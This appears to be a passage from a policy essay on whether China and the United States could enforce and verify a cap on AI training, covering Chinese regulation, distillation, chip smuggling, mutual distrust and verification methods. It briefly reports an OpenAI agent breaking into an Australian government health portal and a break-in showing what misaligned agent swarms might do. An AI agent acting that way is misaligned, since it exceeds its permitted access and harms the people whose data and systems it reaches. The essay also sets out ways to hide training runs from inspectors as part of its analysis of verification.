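Chinese agencies compete for authority, and companies can benefit from their disputes. In 2009 the press and publications agency ordered NetEase to stop charging for *World of Warcraft*. The culture ministry announced that the agency had no right to give that order, and NetEase kept the game running while the two bodies argued.

Companies have contested AI rules more quietly. In April 2023 the CAC, the internet regulator, published draft rules on generative AI. They covered developing the technology as well as offering it to the public, and they required generated content to be true and accurate, a standard no chatbot could meet. Companies and legal scholars objected. In July the CAC issued the final rules jointly with six other agencies, including the industry and science ministries and the state planning agency, which want the industry to grow. The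 final rules required companies only to take effective measures to improve accuracy, and exempted those that develop AI without offering it to the public in China.

The change was sensible, but under these rules a company can still train a model of any size and use it internally without registering it. A treaty would most need to cover this activity.

Local governments have their own reasons to shield companies, which *Local detours on a narrow path* identifies as a problem for a proposed AI treaty. In March 2025 alone, city-owned funds from Hangzhou, Zhuhai and Chengdu invested in Z.ai. Those cities would lose money if Beijing punished the company. Their officials would also lose a local success to show their superiors, which may matter more to their careers than the money.

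China has already tried to stop one kind of large-scale computing, Bitcoin mining. Miners fill buildings with specialised chips and run them day and night, so an inspector would look for much the same signs as in AI training: heat, hardware deliveries and heavy electricity use. In May 2021 the central government ordered a crackdown. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, which estimates each country's share of world mining from the machines' internet addresses, put China's share at 44 percent in May, zero in July and August, and 22 percent in September.

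Miners could not have rebuilt a fifth of the world industry in a month, so many had probably kept going over the summer and disguised their location until the inspections eased. The crackdown seems to have halved China's share and driven the remaining miners into hiding.

Xiao Yi, the Party secretary of the city of Fuzhou in Jiangxi province, backed a cryptocurrency mining company with about 160,000 machines, which at times used a tenth of the city's electricity. According to the case against him, he had departments falsify statistics and reclassify the power use to hide the mining. In 2023 a court sentenced him to life in prison for abuse of power and bribery, but the mining had gone on for about four years.

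In one respect, a cap on AI training would be easier to enforce than a ban on Bitcoin mining. Bitcoin miners can earn money in small groups, whereas a frontier training run needs tens of thousands of advanced chips working together, and few sites in China have that many. But a local Party secretary would be more eager to protect an AI laboratory than a Bitcoin mine, because Beijing has been telling officials for years to build up the AI industry, which it never did for Bitcoin.

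The mining crackdown was typical of Chinese regulators, who often neglect a problem until it embarrasses someone senior, attack it for a few months and then move on. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, writes in *High Wire* (2024), her book on China's regulation of technology companies, that officials act late, overdo it, and relax when the economy suffers. In the first phase of a 2025 campaign against AI misuse, the CAC acted against more than 3,500 AI products and removed 960,000 pieces of content.

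Enforcement campaigns can work, as they did when inspectors checked foam factories for CFC-11. They suit problems that build up slowly and remain visible. But a large training run may take two or three months, so a laboratory could start one after a campaign and finish before the next. Officials would need to monitor the big data centres all year, which is more tedious than a campaign and earns them less praise.

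### The controls Beijing already has

Yu (2026), in *China's Approach to AI*, notes that observers often call Chinese AI regulation "vertical", meaning that it has separate rules for each technology, in contrast with the European Union's "horizontal" approach. Since March 2022, companies have had to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion, such as the one that picks videos for TikTok's Chinese sister app. Since August 2023, they have also had to assess chatbots and similar services and register them with the CAC before opening them to the public. Officials treat this registration in practice as a licence, and they had registered 346 services by the end of March 2025.

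To meet a 2024 technical standard, a company must have a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and show that at least 90 percent of its model's answers are acceptable. The model must refuse at least 95 percent of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5 percent of those it ought to answer. The standard lists 31 risks, beginning with content that violates "core socialist values".

Sceptics say that "safety" in China means protecting Party rule, and the standard mostly supports this view. It instructs developers to be careful with AI that might deceive people, copy itself or help to make biological weapons, but it sets no test for any of these, whereas it specifies refusal rates for forbidden content to the nearest 5 percent.

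Still, companies obey the censorship rule. They delay products, pay for testing and make their chatbots worse at answering questions about Chinese history, none of which helps them compete. This is probably the best evidence that Beijing can impose a costly technical rule on every major developer at once. The rule works because anyone with a phone can check whether a chatbot discusses the Tiananmen Square massacre, and users report the ones that do. It is harder for people outside a laboratory to check how long its last training run took.

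Registration covers services, so it gives Beijing less control over weights that a company publishes for anyone to download. That may change. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported in July that policy analysts thought tighter rules might be imminent as Chinese models caught up with the frontier. The House chairmen mention reports that Beijing has considered restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models. If Beijing told Moonshot or Alibaba to stop publishing weights and they complied, that would be useful evidence that it can control something developers value.

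Beijing has also shown that it will hurt its largest technology companies. In November 2020 regulators stopped the payments company Ant Group from selling about $37 billion in shares, two days before trading was due to begin. The next year they fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan (about $2.8 billion at the time) for abusing its market power. In 2022 they fined the ride-hailing company Didi about $1.2 billion over its handling of data, after Didi listed its shares in New York against the regulators' wishes.

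These cases undermine the claim that the Party lets favoured companies ignore the rules, since Alibaba was about as favoured as a private company could be. They are weaker evidence of whether the Party would punish a company for breaking a promise to foreigners, because in each case officials were defending the Party's own interests. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, had insulted financial regulators in a speech just before they acted.

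Chinese officials can control AI companies' staff as well as the companies themselves. In 2025 American newspapers reported that the authorities had told leading AI executives to avoid visiting the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees had been made to hand in their passports. In March 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that China had barred two founders of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, from leaving the country while officials reviewed its sale to Meta. A government that can stop engineers from leaving can also summon them to explain a training run. But travel restrictions would also make it harder for an engineer to go abroad and report a training run that the government had ordered.

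### Distillation of American models

China has little record of policing its AI developers on another country's behalf, but the dispute over distillation shows how it responds when a foreign government complains about them. On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (AA26-251A). It accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, of copying abilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024.

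The agencies say the companies collected billions of tokens, the fragments of words that models process and generate, partly through resellers because the American companies prohibit such use and restrict access from China. The agencies also say that distillation is the core of how these six companies develop AI, and that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost figure is misleading because it leaves out the cost of this data.

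The agencies think all this happened "likely with Chinese government awareness". American intelligence analysts conventionally use "likely" for a probability of 55 to 80 percent. If the agencies meant it that way, they allow a 20 to 45 percent chance that Beijing did not know. A government can also know that its companies break foreign rules without having asked them to.

Stan (2026), in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, called the detail about each company unusually specific, but some of it can't be right as written. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used to train R1 and V3 between late 2024 and mid-2025. The list includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out in August and September 2025, months after DeepSeek released R1 and V3. The agencies may have meant later updates of those two DeepSeek models, but they do not say so.

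The general accusation also has support beyond the advisory. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), published in February, reported that the company had traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese developers. It attributed over 13 million to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. Anthropic said technical records linked some of the accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers and senior Moonshot staff. If so, these were company projects, not the work of a few freelancers.

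Anthropic competes with all three companies and argued for export controls in the same announcement. Its numbers are also hard to interpret without knowing what the companies did with the answers. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens. Even if each of the 150,000 exchanges contained 5,000 tokens, they would come to only 0.005 percent of that. But one of the last stages of training R1 used only about 800,000 examples, so 150,000 good answers could make a real difference there. DeepSeek told the reviewers of its *Nature* paper that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, though its web training data might have included some text generated by those models.

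Anthropic found that DeepSeek, in some of its requests to Claude, asked for censorship-safe ways to answer questions about dissidents and Party leaders, probably to train its own models to avoid those subjects. If Anthropic is right, DeepSeek broke an American company's rules to follow China's, and was more worried about the CAC than about Anthropic.

China's Ministry of Commerce, in *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), replied on 9 September that the accusation had "neither a factual nor a legal basis". It called distillation a neutral and common method, said American companies distil Chinese models, and complained that some American companies impose unfair terms on users, such as broad geographic restrictions. It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies, but offered to discuss the matter in the intergovernmental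 dialogue on AI.

In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling American models to build Kimi K3, the ministry had likewise denied the charge in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, while arguing that the practice was widespread. The two positions are hard to reconcile, because the ministry has no reason to deny distillation if it is harmless and no need to defend it if Chinese companies have not done it. The comparison with American companies is also weak, because Chinese developers publish their weights for others to build on, while American developers forbid rivals to train on their models' answers.

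None of this breaks a promise Beijing has made about AI. The promise it comes closest to breaking is the 2015 pledge not to "conduct or knowingly support" cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property for commercial advantage. It is a stretch to call it theft when a customer, even one using a false name, keeps the answers a model gives. An American official could argue that Beijing knew about the distillation and supported it by financing the companies, but financing a company is not the same as supporting everything it does.

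The case does show that six of China's leading developers probably evaded a restriction they disliked, when doing so saved them money and nobody in China would punish them. Treaty negotiators would have to assume that these companies would try to evade a cap on training too, and that the Chinese government might defend them at first, as it did the makers of illegal CFC-11 before closing them down.

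Even a willing government would struggle to enforce a ban on distillation by monitoring network traffic. Ten billion tokens of English text take up about 40 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. Beijing would do better to go after the resellers that supply the laboratories. Local regulators have already acted against Chinese websites that offered ChatGPT to the public without registering it, so they know how to find such businesses. Washington could use the dialogue to ask for the same action against these resellers. Beijing would lose little by agreeing except the benefit of the copying, and American companies could see from their own records whether the traffic fell.

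### Smuggled chips

The United States began restricting sales of its best AI chips to China in October 2022, and smugglers have supplied some of the demand since. American prosecutors have brought a run of cases:

- In November 2025, prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that sent about 400 of Nvidia's A100 chips to China. They had used a company registered as an estate agent, which never dealt in property.
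- In December 2025, a Houston company and its owner had pleaded guilty in a case involving at least $160 million worth of Nvidia's H100 and H200 chips. The smugglers relabelled the chips with the name of a company that did not exist.
- In March 2026, prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the American server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. They said that a buyer in South-East Asia had bought servers worth about $2.5 billion, many of which went on to China, and that the conspirators set out dummy servers to fool inspectors.

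Court cases cover only the smugglers who got caught. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, 2025) estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody tracks where a chip goes after its first sale. A treaty that limited computing power would have to begin with a count of China's chips, and even the Chinese government may not know the number.

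In January 2024 Reuters found public tenders showing that Chinese military institutes, state AI laboratories and universities had bought small numbers of restricted Nvidia chips. Chinese law does not forbid such purchases, so the buyers did not hide them. Beijing regards the US export controls as illegitimate and has never promised to respect them, so buying the chips does not break any Chinese commitment.

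Chip smuggling shows less about China's honesty than American politicians tend to suggest. In April 2026 the House Select Committee on China's *Select Committee Investigation Reveals China's History of AI Chip Smuggling* presented it as part of a campaign by Beijing to acquire AI by legal and illegal means, but the committee also blamed gaps in American policy and enforcement. Many of the accused lived in the United States, and the goods passed through American companies and countries friendly to Washington. If the American government could not stop a Texas company from relabelling chips, Beijing's failure to control every Chinese company would not prove that it wasn't trying.

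The dummy servers are more worrying for an AI agreement because they suggest that, with billions of dollars at stake, people will build a fake data centre to satisfy a visitor who only counts machines. A Chinese laboratory that wanted to exceed a cap could try the same, with or without its government's help.

Beijing has also shown that it can police the chip trade when it wants to. In September 2025 the CAC told Alibaba, ByteDance and other companies to stop buying a chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In October, the *Financial Times* reported that customs officers at major ports were searching shipments for Nvidia products, and had expanded the searches to advanced chips that might breach American export controls. The aim was to make Chinese companies buy Chinese chips, but for a while the searches also helped enforce the American controls. Under a treaty, customs officers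 would have to keep searching even when the smuggled chips would help China.

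## Why does Beijing distrust Washington on AI?

Chinese officials have never accepted that the American chip controls are mainly about security. They see the controls as an attempt to hold back China's whole economy, and they suspect that American proposals to slow AI have the same purpose. Their suspicion rests partly on what American officials have said and done in public, and an agreement would have to overcome it as well as American suspicion of China.

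### Chip controls as containment

In September 2022, President Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said it was no longer enough for the United States to stay a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as AI chips. It had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later, Washington announced its first broad controls on AI chips. Officials have since insisted that the controls cover only a few technologies with military uses. But the chips that help to design weapons also run chatbots, so the controls limit China's civilian companies as well as its army.

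The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that cannot buy controlled American goods without a licence. In January 2025 it added Z.ai, saying the company was helping to modernise China's military. Eight months earlier, Z.ai had been the only Chinese company to sign the safety commitments at the Seoul summit. In March 2025 the department added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had hosted a meeting where Chinese and Western scientists drew up red lines for AI. The department may have had good military reasons in both cases, but other Chinese laboratories could see that joining safety work did not protect a laboratory from American sanctions.

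New restrictions have also tended to come around the time of talks. In September 2025, two weeks after trade negotiators met in Madrid, the department extended the Entity List to companies at least half owned by those already on it. China responded with broad controls on rare earths, and the two governments suspended both measures after Trump and Xi met in October. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) asked both sides not to impose new sanctions just before a dialogue. Washington does not seem to have taken that advice. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) listed new American curbs on AI chips among the strains on relations at the time of the Shenzhen summit.

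Xiao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, says distrust has spread to ordinary products. Washington has restricted Chinese humanoid robots and power inverters on security grounds. China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba then banned its staff from using the model. Xiao also blames Beijing, which asked for serious technical talks but published no agenda.

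### The language of safety

Dong Ting, also of Tsinghua, accepts in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* (2026) that frontier models pose real cyber, biological and chemical risks, but argues that American institutions set most of the standards for judging them and base those standards on American firms' products. Dong argues that terms such as "safety case" (a developer's structured argument that a model is safe enough to release) have become tools of industrial policy, used to shield some companies, control who can enter a market and give export controls "a respectable name".

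Dong's main example is Anthropic's Mythos, which the company offered to selected institutions in April 2026 and to the public only later, after adding safeguards. Dong says access to American models depends more on geopolitical camps than on safety records. Access affects security as well as business. If a model is unusually good at finding software flaws, the organisations that get it first can repair their systems first. Chinese banks and power companies use much of the same software.

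Anthropic has lent some support to Dong's argument by arguing for safety and American leadership together. Chhabra (2025), speaking for the company at a Senate hearing, called access to advanced chips and chipmaking tools the most significant controllable factor that could let the Chinese Communist Party close the gap. Since September 2025, Anthropic has also refused to serve companies majority-owned by entities based in China, wherever those companies operate.

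But the charge goes too far if it means safety is only a pretext. Releasing a strong hacking model to everyone at once would have been worse for Chinese companies too. MiniMax made a similar choice with its M4 model, reserving its most dangerous abilities for approved Chinese research institutions. Shanghai AI Laboratory and DeepSeek have also adopted the idea of red lines, which they would be unlikely to do if the idea served only American firms.

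### Threats from American AI

Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, set out the official fears in an essay on 13 September 2026. According to *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI*, he accused "hostile forces" of spreading political rumours with AI-generated content and warned that "certain countries" could use American models to mass-produce cyber weapons. He promised more cooperation on AI, especially with developing countries, but did not mention the talks with Washington due later that month.

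A security minister's job is to look for foreign threats, so the essay is limited evidence of how worried Xi is. But the fear of American hacking is reasonable. The leading American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3 on a test of building attacks from known flaws, and American intelligence agencies hack Chinese targets, just as Chinese agencies hack American ones.

Chinese state television has also raised the risk of military accidents. Lu (2026), in *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？*, relayed a CNN report that an AI tool had wrongly identified a merchant ship's cargo as nuclear material. American forces were reportedly preparing to board the ship when an officer rechecked the intelligence. Lu discussed the incident alongside the Pentagon's plan for an "AI-first" fighting force.

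Lu also described how an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal in June. OpenAI noticed the breach in August and told Australia on 10 September. Australia is one of America's closest allies, so Chinese officials could fairly wonder how long they would wait for a similar message through the new incident channel.

### What Amodei asked for

Amodei's essay of 12 September brought most of these suspicions together. He wanted to slow down because AI was beginning to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He proposed that developers take enough time to make each model safe and that outsiders confirm they had done so. He did not propose halting training.

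His plan had three steps, which could overlap:

- Each frontier company would give outside evaluators the kind of continuous access that employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress, with government help where the law made such coordination difficult.
- Democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

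Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reported that Amodei also urged Washington to block sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking machines to Chinese buyers, and to act against smuggling and China's use of data centres abroad. Amodei also wanted a crackdown on distillation and better protection against theft of model weights. He told CBS News that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

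Chip controls matter to the slowdown because a longer American lead would let American laboratories slow down for longer before China caught up. Suppose Chinese laboratories are three months behind and continue at full speed while American ones work at half speed. After six months the Americans have made three months' progress and the Chinese six, so the lead is gone. With a twelve-month lead, the Americans could work at half speed for two years before China caught up. Tighter controls would therefore give American laboratories more time for safety work even if Beijing never agreed to anything.

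The same logic gives Beijing reason to be suspicious. The better the controls worked, the less Washington would need China's agreement, so the third step could become optional.

### How far the Chinese criticism holds

The *Global Times* led the criticism of Amodei. In a commentary that Beijing Daily's *瞄准中国AI！美国“科技右翼”端出冷战剧本* (2026) reproduced, it accused him of planning to choke off China's technology first and negotiate a joint slowdown afterwards. It said his real aim was to preserve American dominance and shut China out of governing AI. It also linked the plan to Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on the supply chain for chips and AI.

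China's Foreign Ministry was much milder. Its entire answer, in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026* (2026), was three sentences long and did not mention Amodei or chips. The diplomats probably wanted to avoid disrupting the summit ten days later. Stan quotes a harsher reply from the commerce ministry about American "technological hegemony", but ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) connects that ministry's recent remarks to the American advisory on distillation, so Stan may have linked the reply to the wrong event.

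The charge that Amodei wants to slow China down is correct by his own account. Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026) quotes him as expecting his measures to "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years". The charge that he wants to exclude China from governing AI is much weaker, since he wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China".

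Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, told the *Global Times* that these two positions contradict each other. They are logically compatible, and McGuire also wants to build a bigger lead before negotiating, but in practice China would need a reason to agree. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society asked what cooperation on safety would look like if Washington also restricted China's access to computing power. In the 1990s, China cut its nuclear exports under American pressure, but it also got access to American nuclear trade. If the chip controls would stay in place whatever China did, Beijing would have far less reason to accept a cap.

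Chinese critics also see a commercial motive. Xiao told the *Global Times* that Anthropic wants protection from cheaper Chinese open models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people believe its product will decide the fate of nations, and that this raises the company's value. Some Americans are suspicious too. Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

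These interests are real, but a proposal that benefits its author can still be right. Anthropic has also made some sacrifices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The delay is some evidence of sincerity, though it is a small sacrifice, and refusing Chinese-owned customers will do little to reassure Beijing.

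Irene Zhang (2026), in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*, thinks Chinese observers underestimate how sincerely many Americans hold their beliefs. She told a Chinese acquaintance who works around AI that Amodei wants democracies to win because he prefers democracy, and the acquaintance found this almost too simple to believe. She writes that political analysts in Beijing look for the interests behind American positions and often miss the convictions and the infighting.

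Beijing might not be any calmer if it understood Amodei better. A businessman protecting his profits can be bought off, but someone who sincerely believes that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger will keep trying to prevent one. Shengyu Liu, the DeepSeek engineer, has the same fear about Anthropic. He compared Anthropic controlling the most advanced AI to Hitler getting the atomic bomb before the Allies. The comparison is grotesque, but Zhang found overwhelming support for Liu's post among Chinese technologists online.

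In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) argues that Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it, and asks how China would react if the United States gained an overwhelming advantage. Amodei's plan depends heavily on the answer, because China might take more risks with its own models if it expected to fall hopelessly behind.

### The agreements Washington has left

Beijing's doubts about American promises also rest on a long record. Three withdrawals come up most often:

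| Agreement | What it limited | Washington's stated grounds for leaving | Was the other side complying? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972; left in 2002 | American and Soviet missile defences | Terrorists and "rogue states" might get missiles | Broadly yes by then |
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015; left in 2018 | Iran's nuclear programme | Its limits expired too soon and did not cover missiles or Iran's conduct in the region | Yes, according to IAEA inspectors |
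| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987; left in 2019 | Ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres | Russia had deployed a banned missile, and China was free to build them | No, and NATO governments agreed |

The INF withdrawal is the easiest to defend, because Russia had secretly broken the treaty and denied it for years. The INF and ABM withdrawals were both lawful, because each treaty let a party leave with six months' notice if extraordinary events threatened its supreme interests, and Washington gave that notice.

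China belonged to neither treaty, but both US withdrawals affected its security. When the United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002, China had only about 20 missiles that could reach the American mainland, so even a limited missile defense might have threatened its ability to retaliate. The INF Treaty would have banned the launcher that the US Army took to the Philippines in 2024, which can fire cruise missiles at the Chinese coast.

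The Iran case is the hardest to excuse. China had helped negotiate the deal, which had no withdrawal clause. Washington reimposed sanctions it had agreed to lift, even though inspectors were still reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. It later punished Chinese companies for buying Iranian oil. The deal was a political commitment and not a treaty, as American officials could point out, but a one-page AI understanding between two presidents would have the same status.

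Chinese diplomats complain even more about Taiwan. In a joint statement of August 1982, the United States said that its arms sales to the island would not exceed recent levels in quality or quantity and that it intended to reduce them gradually. Ten years later, the first President Bush agreed to sell Taiwan 150 F-16 fighters. Washington says the promise always depended on China seeking a peaceful settlement, a condition President Reagan spelled out in a secret memo. Beijing might reasonably worry that Washington would attach a similar condition to an AI cap in another unpublished memo.

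Washington has also kept a WTO ruling from taking effect. In 2020 a panel found that American tariffs on Chinese goods broke trade rules. The United States appealed to a body that could no longer hear cases because Washington had blocked the appointment of its judges.

### Reversals on chips

American chip policy has changed direction several times since 2025. Nvidia had designed its H20 chip to stay within American limits, but in April 2025 the Trump administration stopped its sale to China. The administration allowed sales again in July, and in August it arranged to take 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump approved sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25 percent of the revenue, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic boss Dario Amodei slams Trump over ‘crazy’ decision* (2026). Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei compared this to "selling nuclear weapons to North Korea", according to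 Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). By November 2026 Washington was imposing new curbs.

These reversals weaken the theory that Washington has a settled plan to contain China, since a government with such a plan would not have allowed sales of the H200. They also undermine the claim that the controls are purely about security, because giving the Treasury a quarter of the price does not make a chip less dangerous to export. The main problem for negotiators is that chips are the obvious reward for Chinese compliance, but Beijing would have to discount any promise of chips that Washington might reverse within months.

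### Would a deal outlast the president who signed it?

Trump has fairly consistently rejected global AI rules. He did so again in Shenzhen, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). This breaks no promise, and neither does China's refusal to limit its warheads, but it means that Washington, too, has yet to accept the kind of limit that sceptics say China would violate.

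If Trump or a successor signed an AI agreement, the next president might cancel it. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations, the type of threshold an AI treaty might use. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. A treaty needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate, but even that may not bind a later president. In 1979 the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to President Carter's decision to end the defence treaty with Taiwan, a withdrawal that Beijing had demanded.

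Suppose the two countries agreed to a ten-year cap in mid-2027, and each new presidential term brought a one-in-three chance of withdrawal. The cap would have to survive three inaugurations, so its chance of lasting would be about 30 percent.

Congress could improve those odds. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without the approval of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. It could attach a similar rule to an AI agreement, though no court has tested such a rule. Congress also wrote the chemical weapons ban into American law and funded the destruction of the US stockpile year after year. The United States finished that work, late, under the fifth president to take office after it signed the ban.

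### Is leaving openly better than cheating?

Americans can answer that they withdrew openly and so warned the other side, which secret cheating would not have done. This is a good answer for the ABM and INF treaties, as it is for China's open refusals to sign. It is weaker for the Iran deal, because Iran was keeping its side when Washington stopped keeping its own.

A notice period also protects a country only if it can use the time to prepare. If the United States gave six months' notice that it was leaving a cap on training, it could soon start training runs several times larger than any China could manage. China could not close that gap in six months, because a new chip factory takes years to build. Beijing therefore has to worry about a legal American exit as much as Washington worries about Chinese cheating. A notice period of several years would reduce the danger. So would a right to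 buy more chips once either side had announced that it was leaving, but it is hard to imagine the Senate approving such a right.

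## What could each side check about the other's AI development?

Governments that distrust each other need agreements that would leave evidence if broken. Inspectors could not verify a promise of "no unsafe superintelligence", because no instrument measures how safe or intelligent an AI system is, and the US and Chinese governments would disagree about both.

Negotiators would have to replace that goal with a claim that an inspector could disprove. For example, China might claim that none of its declared data centres used more than 10^26 operations in a training run this year. An operation is a single addition or multiplication, and 10^26 was the reporting threshold in Biden's executive order. The claim specifies an activity, an amount, a set of places and a period, so one entry in a data centre's logs could be enough to disprove it.

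Confirming that a training run stayed below the cap would not show that the model is safe, and the cap might also rule out runs that would produce harmless models. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a 2025 working paper from the American research institute RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues warn that governments would need a separate analysis to learn whether obeying a technical rule reduces the danger.

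Checking only what a country declares would also miss anything it hides. Baker and colleagues divide the inspectors' job into four parts. Inspectors have to confirm that a developer produced its models in the way it claims and that those models have the properties the agreement requires. They also have to account for all the computing time at known data centres and make sure there are no hidden ones.

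Governments may leave out of an agreement whatever they can't check. In 1963, negotiators failed to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests and signed a treaty that left out underground tests, which needed the most intrusive inspection, according to the security magazine War on the Rocks.

Shih and colleagues name three complementary approaches to checking AI claims, based on oversight, proof and infrastructure. Other researchers' methods fit these categories fairly well. Oversight methods depend on people who can visit sites, read records and talk to staff. Proof methods use mathematics to prove that a computation happened as its owner says. Infrastructure methods rely on devices in or around the chips. All of these methods work much better if inspectors already know where the chips are.

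### What a large training run looks like from outside

A training run at the cap might use chips that each sustain 4×10^14 operations per second. That is about 40 percent of the top speed of Nvidia's H100, because chips in a real run spend much of their time waiting for data.

10^26 operations ÷ 4×10^14 operations per second = 2.5×10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days

A developer that wanted to finish in 100 days would need about 29,000 chips. If each draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, the site would need roughly 40 megawatts, about as much as 30,000 American homes.

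Almost all of that electricity turns into heat, and the equipment needed to remove it makes the site visible. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) explains that data centres above about 10 megawatts usually have arrays of cooling towers or large water-cooled plants. A 10-megawatt site can fit into a building of 2,000 square metres, and very few American buildings of that size have a cooling tower, so the equipment stands out. The paper cites an automated search of satellite images that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. That search was a single study using public images, and intelligence agencies can probably do better.

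Each side can look for the other's data centres by satellite without permission. Electricity records require the power company's cooperation, but they can also help identify data centres, because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night while an office uses much less after dark. Cryptocurrency mines and some factories have the same flat pattern. Still, a 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, few enough for investigators to look at each one.

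How useful these methods are depends heavily on where the agreement sets its cap. The same arithmetic gives these figures for a run of 100 days:

| Largest permitted run (operations) | Chips needed | Power | Would satellite images reveal the site? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 290 | 0.4 megawatts | Very unlikely |
| 10^25 | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | Doubtful |
| 10^26 | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | Very likely, unless the state hides it |
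| 10^27 | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | Almost certainly |

Existing proposals cover this range. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations. Satellites could not detect runs that small, so their draft also requires monitoring chip clusters as small as 16 H100s. Two other proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set the limit at 10^27 operations.

A satellite image of a 40-megawatt site would show only that a large training run was possible there, because the same chips could have spent the 100 days answering customers' questions. Finding no such site would not rule out a run either, because a developer could use fewer chips for longer. Spread over a year, the run would need about 8,000 chips and 11 megawatts, close to the limit of what the satellite study could detect. A model that took a year to train might be out of date by the time it was finished in a normal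 race, but not during a pause, because rivals who kept the agreement would not be advancing.

Smuggled chips and chips made in China weaken another kind of evidence, purchase records. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It attributes another 1.12 million to China without naming the owners. The 29,000 chips in the example run are less than 3 percent of those, so even a fairly careful count of China's chips could be off by that many. By the middle estimate, enough chips were smuggled into China in 2024 alone for almost five such runs.

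But chips missing from the sales records still need electricity. If a Chinese chip did half as much work for the same electricity, the run would draw 80 megawatts, and the site would be easier to spot in satellite images. Sales records and satellite images therefore cover some of each other's weaknesses.

Better algorithms are a more lasting problem. If developers halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, after three years they could match the original model with 3,600 chips and 5 megawatts. The governments could lower the cap to keep up, but they would then have to look for sites that satellites miss. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the search for hidden data centres is the part of verification most likely to fail as the amount of compute that matters shrinks. They write that even today nobody can completely rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s,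 although one at the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

### Oversight by inspectors and insiders

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes mainly tracking the chips, because hidden buildings are hard to find. Each government would declare its data centres and the number of chips in them. Inspectors would visit, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none left. They would also track new chips from the factory to the data centre.

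The supply chain makes checking easier because few companies can make the best chips. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures almost all the most advanced ones, three firms make the fast memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines. China's own chip factories would also have to admit inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten think a secret factory could not produce frontier chips today because it would be too large and complex to build unnoticed.

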